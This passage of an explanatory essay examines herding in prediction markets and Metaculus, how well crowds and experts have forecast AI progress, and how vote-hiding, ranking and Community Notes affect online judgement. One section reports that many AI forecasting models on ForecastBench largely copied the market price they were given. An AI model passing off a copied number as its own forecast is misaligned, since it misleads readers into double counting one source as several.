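All five differences are in the direction the researchers predicted, but only the first is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign these features, so popular markets may have recovered faster for some other reason. The fourth row still makes sense, because a trader who can look up a second estimate on Metaculus, another forecasting site, doesn't have to treat Manifold's price as the best evidence available.

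The lasting effect looks like herding, but herding can't explain all of it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders who disagree about an event and have limited money. When an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, the traders undid only about 40% of the push, even though none of them had changed their beliefs. They had too little money, and too much fear of losing it, to push the price all the way back. The researchers then let traders learn from the price:

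$$\text{new belief} = \lambda \times \text{price} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{old belief}$$

In the simulation, the push lasted longer when the price was given more weight λ, and at λ = 1 it did not fade at all. In the real markets, 56% of the gap remained after 60 days, about the same as in the simulation with no learning. The experiment therefore shows that random trades have lasting effects on prices, but it doesn't show how many traders changed their minds.

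Small markets are overrepresented in these results. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units, or about $2, to move by 5 points, and the average market had 27 traders. They also ran a smaller test on 110 Manifold markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars. The trades moved prices by 4 points and cost $15.72 each on average. The gap again narrowed but was still visible six days later. Markets with millions of dollars at stake remain untested. Based on the researchers' model, a push of the same size might last longer there, because undoing it would cost other traders more. Someone trying to mislead the public could also keep trading, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market.

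The trades probably did little harm to accuracy as measured by Brier scores. If a price is correct on average, moving it by *d* raises its expected Brier score by *d*², so a 5-point push adds 0.0025 and the 3 points left after 60 days add less than 0.001. But a 5-point push can still mislead readers. If it moves a market on some AI disaster from 3% to 8%, a headline could truthfully report that the estimated risk had more than doubled.

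### Why Metaculus hides its forecast at first

Metaculus collects probabilities directly, without trading. Its Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus hides this number from everyone for a while after a question opens, to keep the first few forecasts from influencing later ones too much. Users can also choose to hide it permanently.

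After the hidden period, copying it is a good strategy for anyone who wants points. Metaculus' Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who always answers 50%. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability *p* to what actually happens receives

$$100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

Suppose the community says 80% and is right to. Someone who copies it gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, so on average they gain

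$$0.8 \times 68 - 0.2 \times 132 \approx 28 \text{ points}$$

without having thought about the question at all. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that constant copying would earn a high Baseline score. They have considered a leaderboard based only on each person's last forecast before the community's number appears, which would reward independent judgment. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which compares people with other forecasters. Copying may do well on that too, since the median often beats most of the individuals behind it.

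A forecaster who copies others adds almost no information to the crowd's forecast, yet the site counts them as another participant. Forecasters have an incentive to copy, but that doesn't prove they do. One user analyzed 626 resolved yes-or-no questions that had less than a year to run and found little sign of herding. If later forecasters had been herding toward the median, the range covering the middle half of forecasts should have narrowed as more people took part. It spanned 22 percentage points with 4 forecasters and 21 points with 32. The median also moved by an average of 7 points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd.

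This check is useful, but it can only detect herding that grows with the number of forecasters. If a third of people always copied the median, the spread might stay about the same. A reader who looked at the data also noticed that people chose the exact median more often than expected, even accounting for their preference for multiples of 5. Some of them may have copied it, and others may have agreed with it independently.

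In the same analysis, adding forecasters helped less as the crowd grew. On 163 questions, the median's Brier score improved from 0.236 with 2 forecasters to 0.197 with 8, but only to 0.179 with 32. Later forecasters also had newer information, so the benefit of numbers alone was probably smaller. The formula for related errors predicts this kind of leveling off, which would happen even without copying if forecasters had all read the same news.

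Scoring also does less to discourage herding when the answer is years away. Someone who copies a wrong forecast about next month's inflation will soon lose points, but someone who does the same for AI in 2040 may have left the site before the forecast is scored.

### AI forecasters that see the crowd's number

AI systems now make forecasts too, and some have seen the crowd's answer first. ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, regularly gives AI models 500 questions about the future, half of them from forecasting sites such as Manifold and Metaculus. For those questions, it gives the site's current forecast to models on the Tournament leaderboard, which tracks the best results by any method, but not to models on the Baseline leaderboard.

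Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that several models copied the market forecasts they were given. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. It repeated the exact market figure for 26 of 122 questions, and half of its answers were within 0.5 points of that figure. At the time it was the highest-scoring model on these questions, ahead of several newer ones.

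Models forecast much better when they see the crowd's number. In the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), GPT-4o had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.069 on market questions when given the market's forecast and 0.124 when given news articles instead, though the instructions also differed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a user's analysis of ForecastBench data, offers a cleaner comparison of models that answered identical questions with and without the market's number. The number helped in 29 of 30 rounds. On ForecastBench's newer index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, these models typically scored 51.5 without the number and 68.1 with it. Repeating the number unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made their forecasts worse.

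In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had matched superforecasters overall. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI scored higher than the superforecasters' median. Dominus calculates that this system and the superforecasters both beat the market price, but that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price they were shown. The superforecasters had also seen that price, and some referred to it in their explanations.

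Good Judgment, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells human forecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that copying "reveals nothing about the model's own forecasting capability". The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but ForecastBench's organizers make almost the same point. Someone who wants to know the chance of an event that no market covers needs a system that can forecast without one.

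For crowd forecasts, the larger risk is double counting. Suppose a market gives a 30% chance that a certain AI law will pass, and three AI systems that have read the market's price also say about 30%. A reader might count four independent sources when there is only one. If the AI systems then trade on the market using those forecasts, its new price will reflect its old one. Metaculus reduces this risk by leaving bots out of its Community Prediction by default. Bots already made a large share of Manifold's trades when Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment. However, those bots looked for wrong prices to correct, which may have helped undo the experiment's random trades.

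## Whether crowds have expected too much or too little of AI

A crowd may be less accurate when its members copy each other, but copying alone doesn't show whether the crowd expects too much or too little of AI. Judging that requires comparing its forecast with what happened. For questions that haven't resolved, the best substitute for the outcome is a forecast from people who answered independently or expected someone to score them.

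Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened may just have been unlucky, so outcomes are a good test of beliefs only over many questions. Comparing beliefs with expert forecasts has a different weakness, because experts can be wrong in the same direction as everyone else. In 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students. A Reddit user who said 40% would have been 31 points above the experts and seemed misled by hype. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the Reddit user would have been closer to the truth.

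### Forecasts of what AI can do

The 8.6% comes from a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters gave to what AI went on to achieve.

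| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first three are standard tests of language models. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. They aren't independent, since one burst of progress could produce all four, so the evidence is weaker than those numbers suggest. The forecasters also didn't underestimate every technology, since they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

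Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a crowd that is probably more like the people who upvote dramatic predictions. Most of its 421 members came through posts on X and a newsletter about AI. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If online discussion makes people overestimate AI's progress, this group should have predicted too much of it.

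| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
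| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents did well on most of the tests but underestimated revenue by almost half. They clearly overestimated how much other people would worry. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results didn't show which group had the better long-term view.

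Some respondents had the advantage of answering late. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was below 24% until OpenAI's o3 reached that score in December 2024, a year ahead of schedule.

Forecasts for 2026 were too low again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks predictions by researchers, executives, superforecasters and Todd himself. In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On this test, the crowd recruited largely on X did better than the expert panel.

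Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

The panel's later forecasts were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and the median member of the public said 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

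The largest misses were in mathematics, where forecasters expected too little of AI. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median prediction was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September, though confirming that proof could take several years. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts had given a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2027, and Todd had said 7%. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict such progress, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

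Experts have sometimes predicted the pace of AI progress well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones with events over the next six years, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But Piper and a co-author found that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both findings can be true, because a crowd can be right about most milestones and still miss the technology that turns out to matter most.

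### Metaculus on AI questions

By spring 2023, Metaculus' Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.210 on 64 resolved AI questions, compared with 0.127 on 1,735 resolved questions about all subjects. The AI score was only a little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a 54% chance would score about 0.21, and one who always gave it 64% would score about 0.13.

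The AI questions may have been harder, and 64 is a small sample. But Metaculus calculated a second forecast that used a statistical model to weight users, and it scored 0.160 on the AI questions. Across all subjects, the weighting barely helped. Some members apparently knew more about AI than the ordinary median reflected.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. The analysis examined whether forecasters expected too much or too little, which Brier scores don't show. Forecasters underestimated scores on tests of AI. They overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

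Nobody seems to have published an equivalent Brier score for the AI questions that have resolved since 2023. Two questions give mixed evidence. In late 2024, the median forecast of 15 people on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025, though not necessarily with a publicly available model. In June 2026, the median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. AI apparently solved one in September 2026. The question also requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it may not resolve for years. But if the solution holds up, the wait for peer review can't explain most of the nine-year gap.

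### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* attracted more attention than almost any other AI forecast, and it contains many checkable claims. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numbers with events. If a change predicted to take 10 months took 15, they counted the pace as 67%. Overall, they estimated that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. They later raised this to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

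The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. By September 2026, Todd reports, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

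The authors graded themselves, which is a reason for caution. But they reported a score of 65%, when averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a more flattering 75%. They rejected that average because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also checked the story's descriptions of 2025 and found most of them about right, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but bungled tasks in practice. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they published it. They overestimated the leading company's advantage, expecting its rivals to be three to nine months behind when the gap was two months at most.

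The more dramatic claims concern 2027, when the scenario has AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence. That year runs from 21 to 33 months after the scenario came out. At 75% of the predicted pace, those become 28 and 44 months, or roughly August 2027 to December 2028. This estimate is rough because the pace may change.

The forecasters' own dates became later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

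In November, the group announced a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they now expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over its entire human research staff.

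People who called *AI 2027* hype because its authors had delayed their dates in 2025 therefore dismissed it too early. The revision doesn't prove the scenario right, because it rests on a rough estimate (METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace), and the catastrophe that ends one version remains untested.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that also predicted very fast progress, had a mixed record by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of its claims as on track, one as wrong, two as still open, and two as too early to judge. The wrong claim was that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, when Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

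### Ed Zitron's predictions

Luu's audit of Ed Zitron is the most detailed test of whether popular skeptics have been right about AI. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, checked the original posts, and removed predictions that were too vague or too obvious to score. Nearly all of the remaining predictions that had resolved were wrong.

In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. He also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that someone should have lost their job over it, but Gemini went on to reach 750 million.

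Luu left out one of Zitron's apparent failures that a Reddit user had included. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which was almost bound to happen because OpenAI was sure to keep losing money for a while. Including forecasts like that would have made Zitron look more accurate without showing any insight.

The audit covers only Zitron, whom Luu chose because he was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen, so it doesn't measure skeptics in general. Luu also expects the audit to contain some errors. But anyone who adopted Zitron's view of AI's abilities became less accurate, as one would expect if the muting view is right.

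Optimists can fail just as badly. Ray Kurzweil claimed 86% accuracy on 147 predictions, but Luu checked the same predictions in *Futurist predictions* and put the figure at 7%.

### Jobs and growth

Crowds have underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow, but so far they haven't underestimated how many jobs it would destroy. Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd writes that as of October 2026 it hadn't. People who predicted sudden mass unemployment have so far been wrong about the timing.

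The most famous failed prediction about jobs is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023, to about 36,000. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores prominent AI predictions, marks Hinton's as a miss. But it scores the prediction by whether radiologists lost their jobs, while Hinton's deadline was for AI to outperform them. Comparing AI's performance with radiologists' could have produced a different verdict.

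The table shows where some dramatic claims stood in early December 2026.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins IMO gold by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet | Came true |
| Radiologists become obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | Failed on jobs |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Failed |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Missed the date |
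| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | Graded a miss, but arguable |
| Big technology companies have run out of growth | Ed Zitron | Failed |
| AI takes over AI research during 2027 | *AI 2027* | Unresolved |
| Unemployment passes 10% by June 2028 | Citrini, as a scenario | Unresolved |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Jacob Coxon | Unresolved |

Citrini's story ends in June 2028, about a year and a half from now. The absence of mass unemployment so far is only slight evidence against it, because most of the damage it describes could still come. If unemployment is 5% in June 2028, people who treated the memo as a forecast will have been wrong, but Citrini never gave it a probability.

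National totals can also hide early effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts expected that the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies who have up to a year's experience would stay near its current low level, and some named AI as a cause. A hiring freeze for beginners could harm them long before it shows up in the unemployment rate.

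LEAP's spring 2026 survey suggests that the public expects less progress from AI than experts do and is also more pessimistic about its effects. Asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Among the public, 42% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Experts' own forecasts of AI's abilities have been too slow, so the public is probably further from the truth there. Nobody knows yet which group is closer on benefits and harms.

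### When a warning hasn't come true yet

Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to judge, because nobody would be alive to score them after the event that would settle the question. The world's continued existence is also what someone who gives extinction a low probability would expect.

Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction over the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the risk is spread evenly, the first person expects humanity to survive the first three years with a probability of about 97%, and the second with a probability of 99.97%. An observer who started out thinking each was equally likely to be right should, after three quiet years, give the first person a probability of

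$$\frac{0.97}{0.97 + 0.9997} \approx 49\%$$

Three years without a disaster have changed the observer's estimate by about one percentage point. The change is even smaller if most of the danger comes near the end of the decade, when AI is more powerful. That applies to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. If someone had been certain of extinction by a particular date, the passing of that date would prove them wrong.

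This protects weak warnings as well as good ones. Testing people who give low probabilities requires collecting many of their forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters and none happens. If those forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster was almost certainly too alarmed. Predictions of extinction from AI can't be pooled this way, because they all concern the same event.

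We also can't simply trust whoever has done best on short-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

The remaining option is to compare crowds' expectations with other forecasts, but the result depends heavily on which forecasters are chosen. In LEAP's spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform most professionals at almost all desk work before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happened at all. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A viral post predicting this by 2030 would look wildly exaggerated compared with the LEAP forecast but ordinary compared with Lifland and colleagues' forecast. LEAP's experts answered before METR's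 November estimate, and some may since have changed their minds.

The panel's question is also slightly different, since panelists predict when most of them will agree that such AI exists. This gives a question about the distant future a way to resolve, but it means that panelists are partly predicting each other's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after the blogger titotal pointed out an error in how it had presented a question of this kind, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

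### Whether popular predictions were more accurate

No published study seems to have compared heavily upvoted AI predictions with ignored ones. The closest evidence is AI Forecast Ledger's record of the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026, five of these had resolved, and one was right. With so few cases, the true accuracy rate for predictions like these could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The site's editors also chose which predictions to include, most came from famous people, and there is no comparison group of quiet ones.

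The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has a better record than AI Forecast Ledger. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. But its authors choose which predictions to make for the next 12 months and grade them themselves, so the difference doesn't show that loud predictions are less accurate.

Even a large comparison of success rates between popular and ignored predictions could mislead. "OpenAI will release a new model this year" is nearly certain to come true, so readers learn almost nothing from it and it deserves few votes. Experts in 2022 thought "AI will win an IMO gold medal by 2025" was unlikely, and anyone who took it seriously learned something useful. If voters favor bold claims, popular predictions could fail more often than ignored ones and still be more informative.

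A fairer test would use old posts from Reddit and Hacker News that made dated predictions about AI. Researchers could pair popular and ignored posts from the same month that made similarly bold claims, using forecasts from that time to judge how likely each claim had seemed. People who couldn't see the scores would then decide which predictions came true. If the test included predictions that AI would stall, it would also show whether voters had rewarded too much alarm and excitement or too much reassurance.

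## Whether different voting and ranking rules improve judgement

Hiding vote scores or changing the order of posts can help show whether votes influence readers. If votes only recorded opinions that readers already held, these changes would make little difference to which posts rise, so if the results do change, the scores or the order must have been influencing people. The posts that rise after the change aren't necessarily better, so a good test also needs a separate measure of quality.

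### Five ways to order the same stories

Before Hogg and Lerman tested visible vote counts, they tested the effect of order alone. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, set 1,518 people the same task, choosing from 100 science stories, but showed no vote counts. Each person saw one of five orders:

- random, with a new order for each person
- popularity, with the most recommended story at the top
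- activity, with the most recently recommended story at the top
- fixed, with the same order for everyone
- the fixed order reversed

Votes in the random order again served as the measure of appeal. Votes in the activity order matched it best, and votes in the popularity order matched it less well. After about 50 people, the popularity list had nearly stopped changing, because the top stories kept collecting votes and a better one lower down could hardly catch up.

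Lerman and Hogg ran the popularity order twice, with separate groups. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, votes in the two runs showed no clear correlation, although 25 stories are too few to rule out a modest one. Two runs of the activity order agreed much better. Participants saw no vote counts they could copy, so sorting by popularity was enough by itself to make it a matter of luck which of the good stories got the most votes.

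But the popularity order gave readers a better list. Most people who saw it found at least 8 of the 20 most appealing stories among their first 20, while most who saw the activity order found fewer than 8. A random order would give about 4. A site that wants to measure opinion might therefore choose a different rule from one that wants to entertain its visitors. The activity order would move a late rebuttal of an AI prediction to the top whenever someone upvoted it, but a few determined users could keep a bad post there by taking turns to vote.

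An item's position in a list may explain part of what looks like copying in other experiments. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares people with AI agents and suggests that choices concentrated on popular items in a sorted list partly because of the items' position, and that this effect was much larger for people.

Sites could also sort by something other than raw popularity. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* models a music market and finds that ranking songs by estimated quality produces more downloads than ranking them by past downloads. Showing people the download counts then increases downloads further. The gain was largest when the songs that looked most appealing were the worst. Forums have a similar problem when exaggerated headlines attract votes from people who haven't opened the article.

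Platforms can also leave the display alone and correct the votes afterwards. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) fits such a correction to 120 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It estimates separately how strongly position and earlier votes sway voters in each community.

### A course where seeing votes seemed to help

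Most of these experiments define "quality" as what people choose without seeing other people's choices. By that definition, social influence cannot improve quality. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, studied teaching instead, because they could measure quality by how much people learned. Their result challenges the view that independent votes are always better.

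The study used two simulated online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art. For each course, ten people answered questions and explained their answers. Groups of 25 then voted for the explanations they thought were good. In the sequential groups, voters saw earlier votes and a list sorted by those votes. In the independent group, voters saw the explanations in random order without vote counts. New participants, about 100 per group, then took a test with only the two winning explanations for each question to help them.

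People who read the sequential groups' choices said they had learned more than people who read the independent group's choices, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also scored higher on tests on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Outside professors who graded the explanations slightly preferred the independent group's choices, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

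The case for sequential voting therefore depends mostly on how much people felt they had learned. A clear, confident explanation might give people that feeling without teaching them much, and a confident AI prediction could do the same. Each course also had only one independent group but three sequential groups, so an unlucky set of 25 voters could account for much of the gap. The sequential groups saw both the vote counts and a sorted list, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

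Public votes on Wikipedia show how copying can inflate a majority. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) examines 198,275 votes in the site's administrator elections, where people can read earlier votes and usually give a reason for their own. It separates reasons that contain evidence from those that defer to earlier voters, such as "per nom", which means "I agree with the nominator". A candidate with 100 supporters, 60 of whom wrote only "per nom", has passed much less scrutiny than the total suggests.

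### Hiding scores for a while

Since 2013, Reddit has let subreddit moderators hide each new comment's score for between one minute and one day. People can still vote during that time, and Reddit can still sort comments by those votes. The delay is meant to let early readers judge a comment without knowing what others thought. Metaculus hides its crowd forecast at first for the same reason.

Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, studied 226 subreddits about software and data science. Only 34 hid scores, typically for an hour. They paired these with 34 similar subreddits that showed scores immediately, and compared the replies to posts over five and a half months. The last three rows are averages for posts that got at least one reply.

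| Outcome | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor-quality replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |

When scores were hidden, people made more contributions of both high and low quality, but fewer that took real effort, such as writing code. Tausczik and Cupani suggest that visible scores discourage people from joining in, because new comments have to compete for attention, but also reward those who work hard on a reply. If the same is true of debates about AI, hiding scores might lead more people to question a dramatic prediction but fewer to spend an hour checking it.

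The subreddits chose their own settings, so other differences between them may explain some of these results. Before matching, subreddits that hid scores had about twice as many moderators as those that showed them. Replies counted as "poor-quality" if moderators deleted them, so stricter moderation would raise the count. Replies with a score of zero or less also counted, and hiding scores might change how people vote as well as what they write.

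The study also can't show whether hiding scores reduced herding, because Reddit doesn't reveal when people cast their votes. An hour may be too short anyway, since 52% of comments came later. Hogg and Lerman's experiment gives better evidence. When counts were visible, people who opened a story recommended it 75% of the time if its count was above the median and 65% if it was below.

Hiding the counts also led people to spend about 40 seconds longer on the task, and those who opened any stories opened 4.3 on average, compared with 2.5 when counts were visible. This extra effort could be worthwhile for judging a claim about AI, though it would be wasted on choosing a song.

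### Separate votes for quality and agreement

LessWrong, a forum where many people debate the future of AI, added a second vote on comments in 2022 so that readers could show whether they agree with a comment. The original vote is for whether they want to see more comments like it, and only that vote affects the comment's position and its author's karma.

With separate votes for quality and agreement, a reader who finds a prediction of human extinction by 2030 wrong but well argued can move it up the page and still register disagreement. With a single vote, that reader has to choose between pushing a good argument down the page and seeming to endorse its conclusion. Separate votes should also make scores easier to interpret, because a comment with +40 for quality and −25 for agreement is clearly one that people valued but disagreed with.

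There is little evidence on whether separate votes for quality and agreement work, and nobody seems to have run a randomized test. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted this system, comments with high quality scores usually have high agreement scores too. This may be because people still upvote whatever they agree with. However, widely read comments tend to collect more of both kinds of vote, which could produce the same pattern even if readers judged quality and agreement separately.

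The agreement score also has limits. Votes from established users count for more, so +8 doesn't mean eight more people agreed than disagreed. A comment that makes three claims gets only one score for all of them. When someone asks a factual question, readers may want agreement to affect the order, so that the answer most people think is correct appears first.

### Bridging between groups that disagree

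*Bridging-based ranking* promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short corrections or context for posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different outlooks find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the model behind this decision, which treats each rating as a sum:

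$$\text{rating} = \text{baseline} + \text{rater's leniency} + \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{rater's leaning} \times \text{note's leaning})$$

The algorithm estimates each rater's political leaning from patterns in past ratings, because raters don't state their politics. It generally publishes a note if the note's helpfulness score is at least 0.4 and its leaning score is between −0.5 and 0.5.

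Suppose 80 raters have a leaning of +1 and 20 have a leaning of −1. The baseline is 0.2, and no rater is unusually lenient or strict. The table compares two notes they rated.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group finds it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Smaller group finds it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| Overall approval | 74% | 70% |
| Helpfulness in the model | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Leaning in the model | 0.4 | 0 |

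A simple vote would favor Note A. The bridging model attributes much of Note A's support to its leaning, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller one. Only Note B passes the 0.4 threshold.

This makes it harder for one side to win by outnumbering the other. According to *Community Notes* (2025), emerging research suggests that notes rated as helpful tend to be accurate in at least some subject areas. But the model does not check whether a note is true, so the result would be the same if Note A were a correct warning about an AI system and Note B a bland remark.

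Many useful notes never appear. Truong and colleagues report that X published only 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Some of the rest surely should not have been published, but Truong and colleagues also cite research finding that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

To measure the algorithm's own errors, Truong and colleagues ran it on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, it left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it left more than 40% unpublished under every condition they tried. It failed completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even though these raters weren't coordinating.

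Real data also suggest that a shortage of ratings is a large part of the problem. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) looks at 529,847 unpublished notes that met every main requirement except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed if more people had rated them the same way. The paper proposes publishing such notes sooner, using the platform's past decisions as a guide.

Warnings about AI might do better under bridging than these figures suggest, at least for now. In the Politico poll, most Harris voters and most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so a general warning could win approval from both. A warning that only a few specialists on either side understood would still fail. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X places raters on a single scale to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. If that scale mostly reflects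 party politics, it may miss the divide between those who expect rapid AI progress and those who think it is hype.

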